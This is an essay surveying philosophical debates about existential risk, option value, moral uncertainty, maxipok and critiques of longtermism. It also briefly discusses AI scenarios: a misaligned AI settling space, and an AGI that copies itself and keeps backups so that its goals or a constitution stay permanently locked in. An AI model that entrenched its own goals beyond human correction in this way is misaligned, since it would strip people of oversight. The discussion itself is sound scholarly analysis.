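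The value of *q* depends on who holds power later and what they care about. Future people may well be wiser than we are if they live in a free and peaceful society, but such a society is unlikely to need ending. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this objection, arguing that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully on whether to continue. The victims of a dictatorship that can't be removed might long for it to end, but they don't control it, and the dictator may be happy.

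A point that MacAskill credits to Philip Trammell should lower *q* further. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or poorly run, so its future will probably be worse if it survives. To continue the invented example, suppose that half of possible worlds are well run, with a *q* of 0.9, and half are badly run, with a *q* of 0.1. The average is 0.5, which makes survival worth 25. But if nine out of ten of the worlds we save are badly run, the average *q* among saved worlds is 0.18, and saving one is worth only 9. This assumes, generously, that badly run worlds are as likely as the others to have good futures.

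Even when survival has positive expected value, it is still a gamble. With a *q* of one half, there is a one in four chance of a future worth −100, and a cautious person might prefer the certainty of 0. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, examine an argument that we should consider the risk attitudes of everyone our choice affects and give extra weight to the more cautious ones, which might even recommend hastening extinction. They dispute that we need to consider other people's risk attitudes. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist, as in Shiller's pollution example, and that this undermines the case for considering the risk attitudes of future people. This is a good reply to someone who wants to be cautious on other people's behalf, but it doesn't help much if the person choosing is cautious themselves.

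### Is preventing extinction good in expectation?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) favour preventing extinction but think option value is only a small part of the case for it. They focus mainly on whether future people could decide not to settle space if settlement would be bad. To do better than we would, these people would need better values, a better understanding of the facts, or more willingness to act on moral reasons. To refrain from settlement, they would also have to meet a fairly high standard in all three respects and coordinate well enough that nobody began settling space on their own.

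They illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. Someone thinks that, after ideal reflection, they would be equally likely to accept a view focused on preventing bad things or a balanced view that also values creating good ones. This person also thinks the future is equally likely to be controlled by good agents, who share the person's considered values, or by indifferent ones. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

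| Correct view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they hold back |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75 if nobody can hold back and −1.25 if the good agents can, so the future is bad in expectation either way. The option to hold back adds 2.5 but doesn't reduce the −100, which is by far the largest loss. In a separate model, where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at 0.07.

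Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their optimism on what future agents might want, because projecting today's world into space gives no clear answer. In their model, the result of that projection is positive if they weight each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more influence. Future agents might value what we would value after reflection, things that don't matter to us, or the things we would most want to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last possibility is much less likely than the others. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no particular objection to flourishing lives. Indifference can still cause terrible harm, as factory farming does, but they expect the good futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue.

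They also argue that human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Another species, aliens or an AI could settle space instead, and pessimists about humanity should usually expect this to be even worse. Future people might also find suffering elsewhere in the universe that they could relieve. They roughly estimate that, if only preventing bad things matters, humanity might reduce disvalue by twice as much as it creates. They call the inputs "wild guesses" and the result an upper bound. One guess is that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse as to goals we would abhor, and the net benefit would disappear if the ratio were 20.

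Their most practical argument is that work to prevent extinction usually has other good effects. Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars also prevents smaller disasters that could leave the survivors with worse values and more dangerous arms races. They estimate that preventing these smaller disasters is worth about half as much in the long run as preventing extinction. International cooperation could make the future better as well as longer. These benefits give even someone who is undecided about the value of survival a reason to support particular projects, and they probably provide more common ground than option value does.

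Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk have positive expected value from many consequentialist perspectives. They are less confident for people whose moral views are strongly focused on preventing bad things, very unlikely to change, and unusual. Such people, they say, would probably find work aimed specifically at preventing extinction unexciting or neutral. They make an exception for work to prevent extinction by a misaligned AI, because such an AI would probably settle space anyway.

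Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied in *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, which gives reasons why the expected value could be negative. They wrote its sections largely independently and did not all agree. One of them still thinks survival is good in expectation, while another argues for an ethics that leans towards preventing suffering. Their disagreement is unsurprising, since the optimistic case depends on how indifferent agents would treat powerless minds, which nobody can observe, and on how much happiness makes up for suffering, which nobody can measure.

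### People who aren't uncertain

Bostrom's four conditions favour some moral views before any deliberation begins. They require far more intelligence, technology and resources, so a humanity that stayed at its present level would never be ready to make the choice. People who believe humanity is better off without some powers would say this prejudges the question. Bostrom could reply, as with technological maturity, that nobody has to use the powers, but acquiring them may be irreversible too. Humanity can't easily forget how to build a superintelligence, and it couldn't recall ships that had left for other galaxies. If irreversibility is a reason to avoid extinction, it is also a reason to be slow to take these steps.

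The condition about uncorrupted values also requires a standard for what counts as corruption. Suppose people become much more intelligent and stop caring about their families as a result. Some would call this progress towards impartiality, and others would call it the corruption Bostrom wants to avoid. The future people would presumably approve of their own values either way, so their approval can't settle the question. The choice of standard is partly political, and some critics think people should make it democratically.

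The argument also has little force for someone with firm convictions. A believer who is certain that God has revealed the purpose of human life doesn't expect to learn of a better one in a thousand years, and neither does an antinatalist who has considered and rejected all the objections. Such people could still learn new facts, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out, but they don't expect to make moral discoveries. Telling them they ought to be less certain is good advice, given how many confident people have been wrong about slavery and much else, but it relies on a view about how to form moral beliefs that not everyone accepts.

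### Weighing theories by their stakes

People who are uncertain about what is valuable still have to decide how to act. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces this problem with the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all the facts about the bed nets and still not know whether she is obliged to donate. Donating may seem the safer choice, because if it turns out not to be obligatory, she has only missed a meal.

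The same thought leads to a general method of choosing the option with the highest *expected moral value*. We multiply the value each theory gives an option by our *credence* in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true), then add up the results. A theory we think is probably false can then determine what we should do, if far more is at stake under it than under the others.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that totalism often determines which option has the highest expected moral value, even for someone who gives it little credence. In one of their examples, about seven billion people are alive, humanity can expect to last another million years, and seven billion more people will be born each century. Everyone alive can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. On a person-affecting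 view, this sacrifices the equivalent of 7 million lives and, in their simplified example, brings no benefit. On totalism, it also saves 700 million future lives in expectation, for a net gain of 693 million. That gain is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the sacrifice has positive expected moral value for anyone whose credence in totalism is more than about 1 per cent of their credence in the person-affecting view. This includes someone who is 98 per cent confident in the person-affecting view and gives totalism the other 2 per cent.

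The imbalance is even greater for settling space. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settled planets, each with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, lasting 200,000 years. If starting this process reduces quality of life on Earth by 10 per cent for a century, a credence in totalism of about one in 100 million is enough to favour it. They call this effect *overpowering*. As the possible population grows, the stakes grow without limit for totalism but not for its rivals in these examples, such as the view that average well-being is what matters.

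So a person who starts out doubting totalism ends up doing much of what it recommends, which is hardly neutral. Greaves and Ord recognise that some readers will reject the method for this reason, and they don't think it unreasonable to do so. They agree that a minuscule credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire shouldn't guide anyone's behaviour, whatever the stakes. But they think totalism deserves a credence of at least 1 per cent or so, which makes acting on it in their extinction example more like buying home insurance. That comparison is fair there, but a credence of one in 100 million is much closer to the cat example.

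Several other methods avoid overpowering or make it less likely. The simplest, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most credible. Someone who finds a person-affecting theory most credible would then follow it even if they gave totalism some credence. But Greaves and Ord point out that someone whose favourite theory has a credence of only 10 per cent might choose an option they were 90 per cent sure was much worse. The method also depends on how we count theories, since splitting the favourite into several versions could make a different theory the most credible.

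Another approach is to rescale the theories so that none has more influence just because it uses larger numbers. We could give each theory the same distance between its best and worst options, or the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. If we equalise the distance using only the two options in the extinction example, each theory has the same amount at stake, and the one with 98 per cent credence determines the choice. But a theory on which the choice is trivial then has as much influence, for a given credence, as one on which it is momentous. Including more options reduces this problem, but someone has to decide which ones to include. Greaves and Ord find that overpowering is considerably harder to produce with these methods, but still possible with some of them.

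Some philosophers prefer to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain, so the totalists might trade their votes on other issues for action against extinction. This seems closer to how people with different values cooperate, and it gives a minority theory some influence without letting it control everything. But the outcome depends on the parliament's rules, and a theory with very few seats may get nothing.

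Expected moral value doesn't always favour survival either. Greaves and Ord also consider *critical-level* theories, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its quality is above a certain threshold. If someone has enough credence in theories with a high threshold and expects future lives to be mediocre, these theories can outweigh the ones that favour survival. Some suffering-focused views can do the same, because the amount of suffering also grows with the population.

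In the earlier example, a totalist who weighs happiness and suffering equally values a future with 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering at 40. A suffering-focused view on which it takes 20 units of happiness to make up for one of suffering values it at 50 − 200, or −150. Someone torn between these views should think survival bad in expectation once their credence in the suffering-focused view exceeds 21 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the two views agree about how much a unit of *happiness* is worth. If they agree instead about how bad a unit of *suffering* is, the suffering-focused view values the future at 2.5 − 10, or −7.5, and the credence needed rises to 84 per cent. Two people with the same credences and the same forecasts could therefore disagree about whether humanity should survive because they put the theories on a common scale in different ways.

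## Do futures divide into acceptable ones and catastrophes?

People who agree that humanity should survive still have to decide how much it matters which future it gets. Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally "OK".

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He added that it will be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices" if many scenarios are about equally plausible and "vary continuously" in how good they are. MacAskill and Assadi quote this caveat in *Beyond Existential Risk* and argue that futures probably do vary continuously. Their argument is meant for anyone who gives great weight to the far future, even if they reject totalism or utilitarianism.

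### A safer world that is slightly worse

In a case called *Strong World Government*, advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time.

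Suppose the undamaged future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of the future is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, forming the government is still the right choice, because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent.

MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which people waste the time or money they control. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

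(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, and the part after it is its *trajectory impact*. For the world government, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

With these values, the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. Under maxipok, we should form it even if it made the future 49 per cent less valuable, as long as a loss that large didn't count as an existential catastrophe.

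The result depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose the world government, instead of certainly reducing the future's value by 5 per cent, had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. The expected value would again be 0.95, but the probability of an OK outcome would fall from 99 to 95 per cent, so under maxipok we should oppose the government. Maxipok gives the right answer here because all the harm falls in a few ruined futures, but it gives the wrong one when every future is slightly worse.

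### Two clusters of futures

*Dichotomy* is the claim that, whatever we do, humanity will almost certainly add either close to no value to the universe or a very large amount. If this is true, we can improve the future much only by making the second outcome more likely and the first less likely, so harms of the second kind would be unimportant.

MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions that they don't challenge. One is that we can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the low cluster. The other is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. They then test a precise version of maxipok, the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with a near-best overall impact also has something close to a near-best existential impact. For example, an action that achieved 90 per cent of the possible overall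 impact might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the possible existential impact.

Dichotomy supports maxipok only if futures in the high cluster differ little in value, even compared with the small changes in probability that people can realistically achieve. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the best available safety programme reduces the risk of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the surviving future is worth 0.95, the programme adds slightly less than 0.01. Another programme leaves the risk at 2 per cent but raises the value of the surviving future from 0.95 to 0.97, which adds almost 0.02. The second programme does about twice as much good, although both surviving futures belong in the high cluster.

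### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom expected something like Dichotomy because he thought that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity capturing an object that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent of it.

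MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The future would then depend on what he wants, which could be almost anything. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he might avoid hearing them. Even without a dictator, people could make moral mistakes, act selfishly, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from doing what they now think is right. Evolutionary pressure probably wouldn't force every society into the same form, because future people should be able to understand such pressures and coordinate against them.

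A more sophisticated argument for convergence is based on wealth. The more people spend on themselves, the less satisfaction each extra unit brings, but the satisfaction from doing good may not fall off in the same way. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on doing good. With 2,000 units, they spend half on doing good, and with a million, they spend 99.9 per cent. In a very rich future, even people with weak moral motives could therefore spend most of their resources on doing good.

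This argument shows that people might devote most of their wealth to aims they could never fully satisfy, but not that those aims would be good. Some might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies for the sake of having them. Each person might want to be the richest, in which case their combined demand for wealth could be unlimited even though each would be satisfied once ahead of the others. Others might fill space with temples to their god.

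A reader in the online discussion of the paper suggested that people who want to do *whatever is right* could share their evidence and end up with similar moral beliefs. This is a better argument, and it would support Dichotomy even if the shared beliefs were mistaken, since the surviving futures would still be alike. But it applies only to people with that motive. Someone who simply wants there to be more whales has no reason to stop wanting this after learning of other people's evidence about ethics.

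### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if there is a limit to how good a future can be and most surviving civilisations would get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended and Earth is a natural paradise. According to their common-sense intuitions, we should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

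MacAskill defended a similar intuition in a written debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He compared a guaranteed utopia with a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia twenty times as large. A totalist should prefer the gamble, which has twice the expected value, but MacAskill finds that hard to accept. He also thinks that views on which each addition of value counts for less have serious problems, and he has no positive view he is excited about. David Manheim, another participant, asked whether nearly identical lives add less value than varied ones. If they do, a limited population could achieve most of the possible value.

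A simple theory of this kind adds up everyone's welfare and applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling, such as tanh. Suppose the value of a history is tanh(N/10¹⁵), where N is the number of good lives it contains. The roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far give a value of 0.0001. The contented Earth, with its 10¹⁶ lives, has a value almost exactly at the ceiling of 1, so settling the galaxy would add practically nothing.

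Futures form two clusters only if the ceiling is in the right place. If it were much lower, humanity would already be close to it and have little left to gain. If it were much higher, the contented Earth would be far below it, and surviving futures would again differ enormously in value. Even in this example, a contented Earth that lasted only ten million years would contain 10¹⁴ lives and be worth about 0.1, in the gap between the clusters.

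Theories with a ceiling also make the value of our choices depend on people we can't affect. If aliens or ancient societies had produced enough value, there would be little left for us to add, which seems absurd. And if the rest of the universe contains a vast population, human actions move the total only a short way along the curve. Over that distance the curve is nearly straight, so someone who accepts a ceiling would in practice act much like someone who doesn't.

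Another problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which huge numbers of beings live long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can accept that future or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the worse outcome is below one in ten. (The paper seems to switch the two probabilities here, but this doesn't affect its point.) Many people find this roughly right, even if they don't think a utopia ten times larger is ten times better.

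If goodness has a low ceiling and badness has no floor, humanity's survival could easily have negative expected value, so this defence of maxipok could imply that extinction would be better. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If common-sense utopia in one system is close to the ceiling, then turning all of them into hells would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. A chance of that outcome greater than one in 10²² would be enough to make survival bad in expectation. A reader objected that people in the future would be able to end lives they didn't think worth living. That makes such an outcome less likely, but the chance would have to be almost inconceivably small for survival to be good in expectation.

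### Only the best uses of resources

The remaining defence assumes that there is a best possible use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else a civilisation is likely to produce, then a future without it is worth close to nothing by comparison, however pleasant it seems.

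MacAskill and Assadi define this claim, *Extremity of the Best*, in terms of how resources are likely to be used if humanity survives. The claim is true if the very best of these uses are on average more than a thousand times as valuable as the rest of those that do some good. The very best uses are those at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient one, and the rest exclude any that come close to the top 0.1 per cent.

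The comparison has to be with likely uses of matter, rather than all possible ones. Valuable arrangements of matter can be likely even though nearly all possible arrangements are worthless. Very few possible arrangements are cars, for example, but General Motors makes cars reliably.

Some of the evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell said that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss he had with epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations tend to increase with the logarithm of the stimulus, so going from ten candles to a hundred feels like about the same increase as going from one to ten. If pleasure works the same way, its peaks should be fairly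 modest. MacAskill and Assadi point out that both could be true. Having twins might not be twice as good as having one child, but holding a newborn could still be vastly better than eating ice cream.

They also suggest asking whether we would choose for ourselves ten years as good as the best experiences of our lives, or three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the first option apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best human one. But we may be poor judges of experiences we have never had. Evolution didn't select for making us as happy as possible, and other beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

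None of this settles much, especially for people who value things other than pleasure. It isn't clear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best, which seems right.

### Shared galaxies and divided credences

Even if Extremity of the Best is true, Dichotomy could fail because nobody controls everything. If groups that produce valorium end up with 30 per cent of the resources in space, the future is worth roughly 30 per cent of what it could have been. That figure could also be 5 or 80 per cent, depending on how the resources are divided. People might also split their own resources between doing good and pleasing themselves. A small increase in the influence of people with better values before space settlement could therefore have a large effect, even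 if it didn't prevent an existential catastrophe.

One reader wondered whether dividing space among many groups might support Dichotomy. Suppose 100,000 equally large groups each have an independent 30 per cent chance of producing valorium. By the law of large numbers, it is almost certain that very close to 30 per cent of them will. Every future in which humanity survives would then be worth about the same, so the main remaining concern would be avoiding extinction.

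This is correct if the 30 per cent is fixed. But the groups would all descend from one civilisation and might inherit its laws, values and AI systems. If a decision made before settlement raised each group's chance from 30 to 33 per cent, it would add a tenth to the value of every surviving future. Dichotomy would then fail, because it has to hold *no matter what actions we take*.

The other general argument is that someone who is unsure whether futures fall into two clusters should average over the possibilities. If they give 50 per cent credence to a distribution with all its probability near 0 or 100, and 50 per cent to one spread evenly from 0 to 100, about half of their combined probability will still be spread across the whole range.

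This would not matter if the stakes were much higher when Dichotomy is true, because the dichotomous possibilities would then dominate the calculation. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several ways of putting different theories of value on a common scale. Some of them make the best futures much better if Extremity of the Best is true, but the same reasoning gives even more influence to more extreme theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 10 per cent that valorium is 1,000 times better than the alternatives, 1 per cent that it is 100,000 times better, 0.1 per cent that it is ten million times better, and so on. These contribute 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the expected value, and the total grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi conclude from this that the method probably gives too much weight to extreme theories. This is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to defend longtermism by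 appealing to expected moral value.

### Do smaller changes last?

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by arguing that changes other than extinction don't last. Extinction is permanent, but laws and values change, and their effects may fade over millions of years. Andreas Mogensen raised this worry in Tremlett's symposium. He thought attempts to improve values or institutions were much more likely to "wash out" than efforts to prevent extinction, unless some event locked the improvements in.

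MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He and Assadi later described two ways lock-in could happen. The first is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. An AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and check that its goals hadn't changed. The second is through space settlement. Enormous distances, protective clouds of dust and threats to destroy whatever an attacker wanted might make a star system very easy to defend, so whoever settled it first could keep it permanently.

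A temporary advantage could also become permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures power for ten years and uses that time to find a way to hold it for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, he can make his rule permanent.

Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in this century, although he said he hadn't thought about it much. Others have pointed out that an AGI would keep learning, and that new evidence might change how it understood its own goals. Even a tiny chance of change adds up over astronomical periods. A regime with a one in a million chance of falling each year has about a 63 per cent chance of falling within a million years, a small fraction of a star's lifetime. No institution is known to have a lower annual chance of falling.

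This doubt is also a problem for maxipok, because Bostrom's category relies on lock-in. A tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if it can last more or less forever. If AGI could keep a terrible constitution in place for a billion years, it could presumably do the same for a mediocre one. Someone who thinks neither is possible has reason to concentrate on extinction, but not on existential risk as a whole.

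### How much does survival secure?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill had already argued for paying more attention to how good the future will be if we survive. He uses *Surviving* for the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value, and *Flourishing* for the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The expected value of the future is then Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

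MacAskill supposes, for example, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, the future would be 10 per cent as good as it could be, which he says is close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. The table includes his other examples.

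| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

In the first example, raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating all risk of catastrophe. But the ratios compare the size of two problems, and nobody can solve either completely. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority.

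Shulman, in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, raises a related problem for arguments that the future's value is fragile because it is the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each at half its best level. The future is then worth about 0.1 per cent of the maximum, which seems to leave a vast amount to gain. But fixing one factor only doubles this to 0.2 per cent, because the other nine are still at half. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, perfecting every factor would be about 4,000 times as valuable as guaranteeing survival. Fixing one would be only four times as valuable, though that is still a good argument for fixing it.

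From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on the statement that, on the margin, work to make extinction less likely is better than work to make surviving futures more valuable (Tremlett, 2025, *Announcing*). Users voted by placing their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and could add a comment explaining their vote. Jordan Arel, who says he requested the debate, argues that AI may soon leave most people with little influence over the long-term future, and that too few people have worked on improving that future for anyone to know yet how hard it is to improve.

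The organisers defined "our" extinction as that of intelligent life originating on Earth, but participants in the symposium interpreted this very differently. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent, because surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn put it at about 90 per cent unless the world enforces a moratorium on superintelligence, because he doubted that such systems would count as life or matter morally. Tremlett himself wanted a world containing only unconscious AI to count as extinction. Participants therefore had to decide which survivors were valuable, even to answer a question that seemed to be only about survival.

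### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

When MacAskill and Assadi posted a summary of their paper on the same forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to their calling maxipok "false". In his collected forum comments, *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that maxipok is a heuristic, so nobody should expect it to be right every time. He thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. He says he might not have accepted the paper's precise version even when he generally agreed with maxipok.

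He also thinks this strict version forced MacAskill and Assadi to attack an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy, and he suggests a weaker one. He says most of the things that could be locked in and take us away from the best outcomes would leave us with a future less than 10 per cent as good as if they hadn't been locked in, so they would themselves be existential catastrophes. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

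If he is right, cases like Strong World Government should be rare, because a government that permanently locked in authoritarian control would usually reduce the future's value by far more than 5 per cent. Forming one would then go against maxipok. This is a good defence of maxipok as a practical guide, but it relies on a claim about what most lock-ins would be like. There is as little evidence for that claim as for the strong version of Dichotomy, and one could equally suspect that most lock-ins would be mediocre.

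MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with work on *grand challenges*, events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. They suggest delaying some lock-ins, for instance by temporarily banning the settlement of space or requiring governments to renew major treaties, and improving those that do happen, for instance by ensuring that no single country or company controls AGI. Cotton-Barratt fairly replies that they haven't shown that pursuing these aims would work better in expectation than following maxipok. A counterexample can show that a rule sometimes fails, but people deciding what to do need a better rule, and it is much harder to tell whether an action makes the whole future 0.1 per cent better than whether it makes a pandemic less likely.

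### How much loss is drastic?

MacAskill and Assadi's summary, *Against Maxipok*, uses "drastic" for a loss roughly as bad as extinction, as does Greaves's definition. If losses come in every size, any exact threshold will separate cases that hardly differ, and with a high threshold, maxipok can favor reducing a tiny risk of a drastic loss over preventing a certain loss just below the threshold.

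A lower threshold causes the opposite mistake. If losing even 1 per cent counted as an existential catastrophe, maxipok would correctly rule out the world government in the original example. But it would also rule out the government if the risk of extinction without it were 50 per cent, since a future worth 0.95 would no longer be OK. Refusing to form the government would then reduce the expected value from 0.95 to 0.5.

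Whether an event counts as a catastrophe also depends on the baseline from which the loss is measured. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, a surviving future is 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, and the chance of survival is 80 per cent, so the expected value of humanity's future is currently 8 per cent of the best. Measured against the best feasible future, an event that guaranteed the 10 per cent future but ruled out anything better would be an existential catastrophe, because 90 per cent of the best feasible value would be lost for good. Greaves prefers to measure loss by the change in expected value, and on that measure the event would be an improvement, from 8 to 10 per cent.

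The obvious way to avoid all these problems is to drop the line and compare actions by their expected value. The threshold for grand challenges is a step in that direction, because it helps people decide which issues to examine and doesn't treat everything on one side as equally good. But comparing actions by expected value requires more agreement about values than maxipok does. Another reader in the forum discussion thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John described attempts to change the long-term future as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values", though he admitted that this description was cynical and oversimplified.

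That is too harsh on some of the proposals, since a temporary ban on space settlement would leave the decision to other people. The worry is more serious for attempts to give better values more influence before space settlement, because each group will think its own values are better. The 5 per cent in Strong World Government raises the same difficulty. Someone who has lived through a civil war might value order so highly that she considers the world government an improvement, and she could still agree with MacAskill and Assadi that a bioweapon killing everyone would be a catastrophe.

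## Who decides what humanity's potential is?

A handful of philosophers, most of them at Oxford, wrote the definitions of existential risk that other people now use. Critics accuse them of presenting one small group's picture of a good future as everybody's potential. This objection doesn't depend on the picture being wrong, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even when she is right that an operation would help.

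### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp give the most detailed version of this argument. When they first circulated *Democratising Risk* in 2021, one of them worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the other at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so they were criticising their own field. They call its dominant framework the *techno-utopian approach* and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and *strong longtermism*, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the very distant future.

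Someone who holds all three will think that an advanced civilisation could contain enormous value, that failing to build one would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", which individual writers match to different degrees, much as countries can all be capitalist and still differ. This is a fair way to describe a movement, but it makes the criticism harder to apply to any one author.

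Ord leaves "potential" undefined and wants humanity to work out later what it should be. Cremer and Kemp reply that he isn't neutral in practice. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on transhumanism and space settlement. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they say he doesn't explain why farming or cities would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cared most about freedom or equality might not think that farming or cities did.

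In one respect they prefer Bostrom's definition to Ord's. Readers can see Bostrom's values and reject them, while an abstract definition may conceal the values of the person applying it, even from that person. Criticising Bostrom for including his values and Ord for leaving his out is consistent if what matters is who supplies the values, because somebody has to supply them before anyone can use either definition.

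Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the three beliefs are unusual is fairly thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. But philosophers don't agree on any moral theory, so basing the field on a rival theory would have been unrepresentative too. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. That survey shows who joined, but not how many other people would accept the association's ideas, which Cremer and Kemp say is unknown. Still, they are probably right that few people hold all three beliefs.

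This unusual view matters more because it has influence. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The field's ideas had also reached the British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General.

### Torres on longtermism

Émile Torres used to defend longtermism, and once defined existential risk as anything that would permanently stop us from using most of the universe's available energy to create astronomical amounts of what we value. In *Against longtermism* (2021), Torres called the philosophy "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

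Torres explained why in a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. According to the essay, longtermists think humanity's potential consists of subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonising the universe and filling it with happy simulated people. If so, they see humans mainly as a stage on the way to something better. The list matches many of Bostrom's examples, but Torres also attributes it to Ord, who deliberately left open what humanity's potential consists of.

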